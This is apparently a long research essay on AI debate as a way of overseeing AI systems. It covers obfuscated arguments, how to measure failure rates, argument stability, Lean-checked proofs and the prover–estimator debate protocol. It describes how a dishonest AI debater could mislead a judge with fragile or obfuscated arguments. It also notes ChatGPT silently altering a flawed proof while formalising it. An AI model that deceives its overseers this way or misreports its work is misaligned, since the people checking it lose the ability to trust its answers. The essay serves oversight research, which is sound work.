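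A dataset of questions that allow obfuscated arguments would not show how common the problem is. If it had 500 questions, its builders might have tried 1,000 candidates or a million, and the rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. They would also search where they expected to find examples, as Barnes and Christiano did. If they recorded every question they rejected, they could at least calculate a rate for that pool of candidates.

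Researchers could estimate how often the honest debater fails by using the textbook questions from the 2025 discussion, which ask whether a book uses one theorem to prove another. The researcher who proposed these questions meant them as a stand-in for research advice. If the theorems were picked at random from a set of textbooks, the share on which the honest debater failed would be an estimate for the whole set. That estimate would apply only to textbook questions of this kind, which few people ask an AI system.

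### Measuring the rate directly

To measure the rate on ordinary questions, researchers would have to draw them at random from real use, so that each type of question appears as often as it does under μ. An AI company could sample from the requests it receives, or a software firm from its pull requests. Questions that researchers write themselves are unsuitable because the researchers choose the mix of subjects. For example, the debate study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used 100 hand-written items, ten on each of ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Writing the items by hand guarantees that each has a known true and false answer.

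Correct answers are harder to get than questions. Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 official physics answers they reviewed were wrong or physically defective. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report on debates over code, logic and mathematics, found that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and its researchers abandoned several datasets for this reason. At a 16% error rate, a set of 300 questions would have 48 wrong answers, which would make a handful of real failures hard to detect.

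Correct labels can also bias the sample. People usually know that a pull request has a bug because somebody found it, so a sample of known bugs leaves out the ones nobody can find, which are the cases the experiment is meant to study. The labels should come from a method that reveals an error without locating it and that neither debater has the resources to use during the debate. For example, a year of use might show that a program gives wrong totals even if no engineer ever traces the cause. For some mathematical questions, a machine-checked proof could settle the answer.

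Researchers should also train the dishonest debater, rewarding it for winning when it defends false answers and letting it split claims as it likes. Before trusting a low failure rate, they should test this debater on factoring questions, where they know obfuscated arguments exist. If it can't find them there, its failure to find them elsewhere is weak evidence that they are rare. The honest debater should have the same computing power as the dishonest one and the tools it would have in practice.

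A lost debate alone does not show obfuscation, so researchers would also have to record whether the honest debater was already confident that the claim was false, and whether it then disputed a true subclaim. Repeating the search with ten times the computing power would identify the weak obfuscation that Irving describes. Researchers should also have debaters defend the true answers to the same questions, to see whether the judge treats those arguments more favorably.

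Suppose they run 300 such debates and the dishonest debater never wins with an obfuscated argument. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of a clean result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

At *p* = 1% this probability is 4.9%, and it is smaller at any higher failure rate. The researchers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 debates without a failure. At $500 a question, which is what Arcadia Alignment spent, those debates would cost $1.5 million, not including training the debaters or paying any human judges.

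The limit applies to this particular debater and judge. If the debater finds an obfuscated argument on only half of the questions that allow one, then about 2% of questions could allow such arguments even though none succeeded in 300 questions. This is true even if the judge accepts every obfuscated argument it sees.

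## Which questions have true answers that can be argued robustly?

A judge can safely reject fragile arguments only if most true answers also have robust ones. Theorists now measure robustness with a number, ρ, which is small when errors in the subclaims cannot easily overturn the main claim. An argument based on a clear majority of drug trials has a ρ of about 4, while a proof has a ρ as large as its number of steps. Many ordinary questions need both kinds of argument, and nobody seems to have counted how many true answers have an argument with a small ρ throughout.

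### A limit on how errors grow

Take a claim that a debater has split into *q* subclaims, together with a rule *f* for getting the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims. The rule may be that all of them must be true, or that most of them must be. Let *z* be the list of correct answers. Now imagine an adversary who replaces *z* with a random list *z′* and can arrange the errors in any way, provided that no single answer is wrong with probability greater than η. Under the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopted in July 2026, the split is ρ-stable if, for every η and every such adversary,

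$$\Pr[f(z')\neq f(z)]\ \le\ \rho\,\eta.$$

So ρ limits how much the argument can multiply the chance of error. If ρ is 4 and each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a 4% chance.

The condition applies to each subclaim's marginal probability of error, the chance that it is wrong, considered by itself. It doesn't restrict how the errors depend on each other. They may be independent, they may all occur together, or exactly one subclaim may be wrong every time.

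The smallest ρ that works equals the fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that changes the result if all the answers in it flip. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the blocks containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible sum of all the weights. The two quantities agree because multiplying the weights by a small η gives the probabilities with which the adversary should make each combination of errors.

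The first version of the paper, from 2025, and the online posts about it used a different definition, based on conditional probabilities. That definition caused an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. Older statements about which arguments are stable may not hold under the current definition.

### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Li and colleagues give the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, so 50 make a majority. In general, if a claim needs at least *m* true subclaims and *k* are true, the adversary has to flip *k* − *m* + 1 of them and does best by spreading these errors evenly over all *k*. This gives

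$$\rho=\frac{k}{k-m+1}.$$

| Argument | True subclaims (*k*) | Needed (*m*) | Errors that overturn it | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with two thirds in favour | 66 | 50 | 17 | about 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Bare majority | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| Chain in which every step must hold | 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 99% |

An error in any one of the chain's 99 steps is enough to invalidate the argument. The argument can therefore be certain to contain a flaw while each step has only about a 1% chance of being the flawed one, so someone who inspects a few steps will probably find nothing wrong. By contrast, if 66 papers are in favour, 16 of them can be worthless and there is still a majority in favour. If a debater claims 66 and the majority is actually against, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, so a randomly chosen one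 has more than a one in four chance of being bad.

The bare majority uses the same rule and the same number of papers as the first argument, but it behaves like a chain of 50 steps. Stability therefore depends on both the margin and the kind of argument.

Splitting a chain into smaller pieces does not make it more stable. A proof with 1,024 steps can be cut in half ten times, and each cut has a ρ of only 2. But the error bound doubles at each of the ten levels, so it grows by a factor of 1,024. For stable arguments, the error bound also grows with depth. If ρ is 4 at every level and each leaf has a 0.1% chance of error, the bound is 6.4% after three levels and about 26% after four.

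A true claim can have both a stable and an unstable argument. Suppose an honest debater claims that a large number is prime. If it divides the possible factors into 99 intervals and says that none contains a factor, ρ is 99. It could instead run the Miller–Rabin test with 99 random bases. A prime passes every time, while a composite number will almost never pass as many as 50 times. The debater can therefore count any number that passes at least 50 times as prime, which gives a ρ of 99/50, or about 2. This argument depends little on any single result, though the judge has to accept the theorem behind the test.

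Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest debater needs only one stable decomposition. The debater must also be able to answer the subclaims in it. Without this second condition, almost any claim would qualify, because an error-correcting code can spread a claim over many redundant subclaims. The debater would usually have no way to know the answers to those subclaims.

### Evidence, law, code and plans

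Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as they do in empirical science and legal arguments. This seems right for well-studied questions with a clear answer. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few retractions won't change the conclusion. The expectation is less convincing for questions that divide experts, because the evidence is more evenly split and a small change could reverse the answer. People may also be more likely to ask for a debate about these questions.

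A legal case usually combines both kinds of argument. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to find that the accused took the property, that it belonged to someone else, and that the accused meant to keep it. All three findings are necessary, but a chain of three has a ρ of only 3, lower than that of the two-thirds majority. Several witnesses and documents can support each finding. Necessary steps become a serious problem when there are many, as in a long plan where each stage depends on the one before.

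In an online discussion of the 2025 protocol, a reader gave the example of whether the largest human is male. Suppose a debater argues from how often a random man is larger than a random woman. If men's and women's sizes follow bell curves of equal width, and there are four billion of each, a frequency of 45% gives about a 25% chance that the largest person is male, while 55% gives about a 75% chance. A small error in an estimate about typical people can therefore reverse a conclusion about the most extreme one. The real frequency is well above 55%, so a small error would not change the answer here, and a debater could instead cite records of the largest known people. But questions about the best, worst or first of something often have this form.

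For a pull request, stability depends on what the debater claims. The claim that the code contains no bugs is true only if every part of the code is right, but tests can support the claim that it does what its users need in nearly all cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debater supply enough tests to make this second claim likely even if the opponent doubts each test individually. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but a malicious line that runs only when someone enters a particular password would probably pass all the tests.

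Most arguments probably aren't stable throughout, because they include at least one step, such as interpreting a vague question, that everything else depends on. UK AISI makes this point in its list of open problems, where it refers to the older definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, one indispensable step has a fairly small effect. Adding one to the two-thirds majority raises ρ by exactly 1, from about 3.9 to 4.9. However, no other evidence can make up for a mistake in that step. If the judge has a 10% chance of misreading the question, the conclusion has at least a 10% chance of resting on a misreading, however many studies support it.

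The theorems about the 2025 protocol assume that everyone knows which parts are unstable, an assumption UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes in those parts to do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks researchers to prove that ruling out the deliberate ones requires less stability. It also asks whether something like error correction, which lets engineers build reliable computers from unreliable components, could turn an unstable argument in ordinary language into a stable one.

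### Whether the evidence is independent

Stability keeps errors from growing too fast, but it cannot make them smaller, because ρ is at least 1 if the main claim depends on its subclaims at all. To become more confident in a conclusion than in any piece of evidence for it, a judge also needs to know that the pieces do not tend to fail together.

Suppose three studies support a claim, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the judge follows the majority. The chance that the judge is misled depends on how the errors are related:

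- If the errors are independent, it is 2.8%.
- If all three studies use the same faulty data, they are right or wrong together, and it is 10%.
- If the errors always come in pairs, it is 15%, which is the most that a ρ of 1.5 allows.

A list of three studies looks the same to the judge in each case.

UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look separate but have a common source. It considers this a general problem of reasoning that is especially serious for scalable oversight. The judges may also be a common source of error. Many people share systematic biases that persist over time, so if ten judges each assess ten subclaims, the same mistake may affect all hundred judgments.

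Shared errors are easier for an opponent to find. If 66 papers all rely on one bad dataset, a debater who knows about the dataset can dispute any of them and win. The judge is more likely to be misled when neither debater knows about the common source, or when the source is a bias of the judge's that the opponent can't correct.

UK AISI has no general test for independence. It suggests studying fields where people will use AI heavily, such as engineering and scientific research, and expects the right notion of independence to differ between experimental results and abstract arguments. It also asks whether a debate could settle if two pieces of evidence are independent. That debate would need stable arguments too, perhaps about who collected the data and when. Such facts are often easier to check than the original question.

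### Letting a program check the proof

Stability seems hopeless for mathematical proofs, since one false step can break them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to give a machine-checked proof of every mathematical subclaim, in a language such as Lean, and to debate only the less precise claims.

This could work because the definition of stability limits the error to ρ times η, and a program can make η almost zero, even though nobody can make ρ small for a long proof. For a proof with a million indispensable steps, keeping the limit below 1% would require a chance of error below one in a hundred million at each step, which no human judge can achieve.

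Until recently, this was impractical because translation took too much work. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, a proof written for people skips many obvious steps and builds on centuries of published work. Lean needs every step, and only a tiny fraction of existing mathematics was available in a form Lean could use.

AI systems have translated what is widely considered the longest proof people have ever written into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Its original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof in October 2026. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million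 lines of Lean in 24 days. The project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books behind the work.

Most of the errors that the work exposed were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published proofs that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list of groups is complete. As Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

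So for forty years, a central theorem of mathematics rested on a published argument with a false step. A dishonest debater who said the 15,000 pages contained an error it could not locate would have been right, even though the theorem was true. The errors also show that a broken proof can often be repaired. ρ measures how easily an argument fails, and a claim can be true even when the argument people gave for it fails.

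### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. A natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

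Larger theorems can take much more work to state. The definitions that matter for Axiom's statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The author considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. In a debate, the judge would still have only a few thousand lines to check instead of 43.1 million, and the two debaters can argue about those. But the definitions also form a chain, since a mistake in one can change the theorem's meaning.

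A dishonest debater could also present a checked proof of a slightly different claim. In a recent OpenAI release, Lean code accompanied 290 theorems. By Xena's count, about 38 of these formalisations do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that they did, but a judge who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks might assume that they did.

A successful check also gives little evidence about the original argument in ordinary language. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations,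 which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the Lean proof uses a weaker estimate than the written paper. These differences don't matter in a debate about whether the theorem is true, but they can matter in a debate about whether someone's reasoning was sound, because the Lean proof may use different reasoning.

The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, somebody published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and a bug made Lean accept it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Another checker had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied the relevant part of Lean's design, so a judge would have been wrong to count it as separate evidence. The Lean team released a fix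 within days. By October, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean came with four additional checkers, including one that the AI model Claude had proved consistent under close human supervision. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, so the two are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

The largest gap is that many questions have no formal version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the optimistic hope that all relevant problems are either precise, like proofs, or tolerant of small errors, like scientific evidence. The social-science project from Li and colleagues fits neither description. The claim that the AI agent broke no important rule at any point in its research depends on a long chain of steps, and Lean cannot check it because nobody wrote down all the rules.

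## What does a guarantee that holds on average over questions promise?

A small ρ helps an honest debater only if the rules of the debate use it. Prover–estimator debate does this by giving Bob, the opponent, an easier task. He only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, whereas in plain recursive debate he has to find the false one. Alice, who made the subclaims, has to show where his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026.

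In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that such code has bugs without knowing where they are, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either. Bob can't name a bug, but he can say that the parts of the code are less reliable than Alice claims. She can't prove him wrong, because she doesn't know which parts work.

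### The rules of the debate

Alice's argument has *d* levels of splitting, with *q* subclaims in each split, and ρ limits how much errors may grow at each level. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she wins a small opening stake.
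2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, which makes the claim come out true (1) or false (0).
4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the stake for that round multiplied by the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign flips. If she said "about right", she receives nothing.
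5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it as the new estimate to dispute.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each random draw tests whether Bob's probabilities for the parts agree with the probability he gave for the whole. At the leaf, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

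The opening stake is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round until they reach 1 at the leaf. If ρ is 4 and the splitting goes three levels deep, the stakes are 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

These growing stakes protect an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and Bob says that its probability is zero, which saves him the opening stake of 1/256. Alice says that his estimate is too low. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, the claim comes out true and he loses 1/64. To avoid that, he has to give probabilities that make the claim come out false. Because the argument is stable, at least one of them must be off by 1/4 or more. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that subclaim. The stake is now 1/16, so Bob again loses 1/64 for an error of 1/4. If he keeps lying all the way down, his error at the leaf is still at least 1/64, and the stake there is 1.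 Wherever he stops lying, he loses at least 1/64, which is four times the 1/256 he saved.

Without stability, Bob could spread the lie over so many estimates that none of them looked wrong. In a chain of 99 necessary steps, for example, he could call the conclusion false while giving each step a probability of about 99%.

### One flaw among ten subclaims

Now suppose Alice lies. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

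Under the new rules, Bob assigns the claim a probability of zero and assigns 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. The claim is false in all of these combinations, so his probabilities are consistent and Alice gains nothing from the consistency test. Each subclaim individually has a probability of 90%, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, or 1/*q*, on each of the nine true ones.

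Alice has to pick one and say which way Bob is wrong. Say she picks at random and answers "too low", and the judge can settle the subclaim at once. Her average gain, with a stake of 1, is

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.09-0.09=0.$$

Alice could instead split the chosen subclaim into ten more and hide the possible flaw again. Bob would then give each new subclaim a 99% chance of being true, so his error on the true ones falls to $1/q^2$, or one percentage point. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she can exploit Bob's uncertainty only if she knows where the flaw is.

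Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because ten separate estimates of 90% don't specify how the subclaims are related. If they were independent, all ten would be true 35% of the time, which contradicts his estimate of zero for the claim and would let Alice win money from him.

A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and collect 0.9 from Bob, even though her original answer was false. Irving replied that the debaters have to be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice were much stronger, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

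The calculation of Alice's average gain also relies on an unstated assumption that the average is taken over many questions. On any one question, the false subclaim is in a fixed place, so if Alice's habits lead her to a true subclaim, she gains a little every time the debate is repeated. Bob's 90% is correct only across many questions, on a tenth of which she chooses the false subclaim.

### Where the question distribution enters

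The main theorem therefore refers to μ, the distribution of questions. Write $V_{A,B}(x)$ for Alice's payoff on question *x*, averaged over the random draws within the debate, and let γ be a small share of questions. Completeness has two conditions. On all but a share γ of the questions drawn from μ, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument, and on all but a share γ the argument must be stable. Then

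$$\exists A\ \ \forall B:\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[V_{A,B}(x)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}\right]\ \ge\ 1-2\gamma.$$

So one honest strategy secures at least the opening stake on nearly every question, against any Bob, however powerful. This is close to a per-question guarantee, because μ only determines how many questions meet the conditions.

Soundness is weaker. For any accuracy η above zero,

$$\forall A\ \ \exists B:\quad \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V_{A,B}(x)\big]\ \le\ \frac{\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[A(x)\ \text{is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

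Bob can limit Alice's average payoff to about the opening stake times the share of questions she answers correctly. The guarantee doesn't require stability, so Alice can't raise her average by more than η by using fragile or obfuscated arguments.

Both averages here depend on μ. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, the theorem guarantees that some honest strategy for Bob beats it on average over questions from μ, but Bob may need a different strategy against another Alice or for another distribution. Because the guarantee holds only on average, Alice could still collect several times the opening stake for a lie on one question in a hundred if she gave up at least as much in total on the others.

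### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

The proof depends on an idea from research on prediction. Suppose two lists of days each give a forecaster's probability of rain. One list also records whether it really rained, and the other records a random outcome drawn with the forecast probability. If nobody in a group can tell which list is real, the forecasts are good enough for any use that group could make of them. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines this property relative to a chosen set of tests. If the set includes every efficient computation, no scientist using efficient computation could refute the forecasts by observation.

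In a debate, Bob is the forecaster, the true answers to the subclaims are the weather, and the tests are short computations that can consult Alice. Write *h*(*x*) for Bob's probabilities and *g*(*x*) for the true answers. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth up to δ if every test *f* satisfies

$$\left|\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim\mu,\ z\sim g(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big]-\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim\mu,\ z\sim h(x)}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big]\right|<\delta.$$

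Alice's own reward is one of these tests. If she could regularly predict whether Bob's estimates were too high or too low, her rewards would differ between the real answers and the random ones, and Bob would fail the test. A Bob who passes every test therefore limits her average gain to about 2δ in each round after the first.

Passing the tests is much easier than finding flaws, because Bob only has to match the patterns Alice can detect. In the factoring example, he can say that each half of the range is equally likely to contain the factor, as long as this is true of the numbers people ask about and Alice can't do better. If the factor were in the lower half for 60% of those numbers and Alice had noticed, she could exploit an estimate of 50%, and Bob would have to change it.

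Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such a Bob by repeated correction. They start with equal probabilities for every combination of answers and look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that separates Bob's answers from the true ones by more than δ. They adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference, then look for another test. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits the number of corrections needed. Bob's final strategy is a record of the corrections, so its size is limited too.

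Nobody can run this procedure on the questions people would want a debate for. Each correction requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims, and computing those answers may take exponential time. The proof shows that a small Bob exists, but not how to find him. Factoring may be an exception, because planted numbers come with known factors, which could supply the true answers. This would only help if the planted numbers had the same distribution as the real ones, the same condition that already limited planting.

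The bound on Bob's size doesn't grow with the number of different questions in μ, so when μ covers a great many questions, Bob can't memorise where each flaw is.

### The price of a good Bob

The proof gives Bob a circuit, a fixed network of elementary operations, in which each operation may consult Alice's strategy. For questions of length *n*, its size is of the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

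The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because *q* subclaims have $2^q$ combinations of answers. The number of steps the correction procedure needs grows with the square of $2^q$, and writing out the whole list of probabilities adds another factor of $2^q$.

| Subclaims per split (*q*) | Combinations of answers ($2^q$) | Cost factor ($2^{3q}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |
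| 99 | about $6.3\times10^{29}$ | about $2.5\times10^{89}$ |

Handling three subclaims is practical, but handling ten is already demanding. The argument from 99 published papers, which has a ρ of only about 4, is impractical unless Alice can break it into smaller groups without making it less stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a constant that doesn't grow with the question.

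The accuracy η also matters, because it has to be small compared with the opening stake. Suppose each claim rests on a majority of three subclaims and the splitting goes ten levels deep. If all the subclaims are true, ρ is 1.5 and the opening stake is about 1/86. If η is 1% of that stake, the expression above comes to more than ten trillion operations for each bit of the question, although the whole tree has only 59,049 leaves.

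The comparison is not quite fair to the protocol, because the expression is an upper limit on what Bob needs and a trained model might need far less. The debate also takes little of the judge's time, since a person checks one leaf instead of 59,049. But the theorem's saving in computation depends on Bob's limit growing more slowly than the tree. In this example, each further level multiplies the size of the tree by 3 and Bob's limit by a little more than 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, the limit doesn't fall below the size of the tree until the splitting is at least ninety levels deep.

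### Whether training would find Bob

Developers would have to train Bob on the results of debates, without the procedure in the proof. Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first attempt to do this with language models in *When Debate Fails*. They used small models, with one to eight billion parameters, for both roles, and the debates were about questions on long passages of text. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

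They updated Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth, so that he could adapt to her. Bob's smoothed accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample transcript he gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he could see the passage. Alice's average reward stayed near zero or below, and the smallest model barely changed its behaviour during training. Alice's subclaims were often only loosely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

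Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and call the failure structural. Their experiment is too small to show that it is structural. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations, and models of this size are far weaker than the ones developers would want to supervise. Guan and Hou say that the result does not refute the theory and that they did not test for obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and they had no way to measure hidden flaws.

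It is still discouraging that Bob didn't learn to give good probabilities even when trained directly on the stronger model's verdicts about individual subclaims. Nobody could supply those verdicts in a real debate about hard questions, and the proof's procedure is impossible to run because it needs similar information.

### Wrong on fewer than 5ε of questions

The theorem about payoffs leads to a theorem about answers at a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best against the other player's best reply, and the other player makes that reply. Alice leads here because Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. In training, developers would approximate this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, as Guan and Hou did.

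Write *S* for the opening stake and *w* for the share of questions from μ that Alice answers wrongly. By soundness, Bob can hold her average payoff to (1 − *w*)*S* + η. By completeness, she could have earned at least (1 − 2ε)*S* by being honest, if the conditions for completeness fail rarely enough. Let α be the amount by which each player may fall short of the best available strategy. Since Alice can't gain more than α by switching to honesty,

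$$(1-w)S+\eta+\alpha\ \ge\ (1-2\epsilon)S-\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\ \le\ 2\epsilon+\frac{\eta+2\alpha}{S}.$$

With η equal to ε*S* and α below ε*S*, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions. Of this 5ε, 2ε allows for questions on which honest play fails, ε for imperfections in Bob's probabilities, and 2ε for imperfect training. If ε is 1%, fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong, but if ε is 20%, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing useful.

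The questions on which honest play fails may need to be much rarer than ε. If Alice's method reports its failures, she knows when she has no stable argument or can't answer some of the subclaims. She can then say that all of Bob's estimates are about right and lose no more than the opening stake. If her method fails without warning, a clever Bob might win up to about a whole point from her. With an opening stake of 1/256, one such debate would cancel her gains from about 250 others.

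The 5ε limit applies to the error rate over all questions and does not indicate which answers are wrong. Among 10,000 pull requests, an error rate just under 5% allows almost 500 wrong verdicts. If 400 of the pull requests deal with passwords, Alice could be wrong about all 400 without exceeding the limit. The limit also holds only while questions arrive in the proportions given by μ.

Alice's payoff in a single debate also doesn't show whether her answer was right, because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it is only imperfectly correlated with correctness. They suggest that developers look at her average payoff instead, which should be close to the opening stake if training has succeeded and fall below a known threshold if stable arguments weren't available. This works only if Bob plays well, since a badly trained Bob gives Alice high payoffs whether or not her answers are true.

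### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities. Bob gave his probabilities one after another, each conditional on the answers drawn for earlier subclaims, and an argument counted as stable if small changes in these probabilities had little effect on the conclusion. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities instead.

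Marginal and conditional errors can differ greatly. Suppose three studies are all sound, but Bob gives a 10% probability to all three being wrong together and 90% to all three being right. He gives each study a 10% chance of being wrong, so his marginal errors are small. But if the random draw makes the first study wrong, he is certain that the second is wrong too, which is a conditional error of 100%. The new definition covers this case, but the old one did not, because it required the conditional probabilities to be nearly right after every possible sequence of earlier answers.

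The correction also changed the definition of stability. The old theorem required errors to halve from the subclaims to the claim. In the example from Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Bob should believe the claim with 95% probability if he believes each subclaim with 90%. The corrected version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the stakes and the amount of computation Bob needs depend on ρ.

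### Does it solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes praised the technical work in her 2025 comment but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. She later added that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the post where she and Christiano described the problem. She also found the title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading and believed it would change in the next version. The July 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

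Her objection concerns honest arguments that are long and fragile, like the honest trees in the physics debates. In prover–estimator debate, true answers that rest on such arguments still lose, because Bob can give many steps slightly too low a probability and Alice can't show that any one probability is far off.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked whether Barnes had known all along that obfuscation was a problem only for completeness. He thought most people familiar with the problem had not known this, and that the result should significantly change their views. Barnes confirmed she had always seen it as a completeness problem. Irving agreed with her first comment, and the 2025 post says the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Nobody in this exchange disputed what the protocol achieves, but they differed over how much of the original problem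 it covers.

Barnes was writing about the old definition, which ruled out every argument in which errors add up. The corrected definition allows them. A proof with 1,024 steps, cut in half ten times, has a ρ of 2 at each level, so an honest Alice can win with it. But the opening stake is then 1/2,048, and if η is 1% of that, the factor $1/\eta^2$ in the amount of work Bob must do exceeds 40 billion. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less work, so for long chains the corrected definition allows a debate but leaves no reason to hold one.

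Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer that it is safer to reject unstable arguments than to accept them. The protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments, so accepting the true ones would mean accepting obfuscated lies too. If Alice has both a stable and an unstable argument for a true answer, training should teach her to use the stable one, because the unstable one loses on average.

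This is a good solution if the people running the debate can do without the answers it rejects. A company that can't get a verdict on a pull request can ask for simpler code or more tests. The solution is less satisfactory for questions that people have to decide anyway, because they will rely on another method, which may have no protection against obfuscation. Training on those questions also gives Alice little incentive to answer correctly. If Bob can defeat a true answer as easily as a false one, she gets about the same reward for both.

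Averaging over questions, at least, may not be necessary. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary and left open how to state this formally. In October, four of the same six researchers (Li and colleagues) published a different protocol that covers the same class of problems and whose guarantee holds for each question.

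## Can a debate protocol guarantee the right incentive on every question?

An older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, already works on every question, but at a high price. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets the debate run in three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument. Wherever it calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step he considers wrong.
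3. The judge checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

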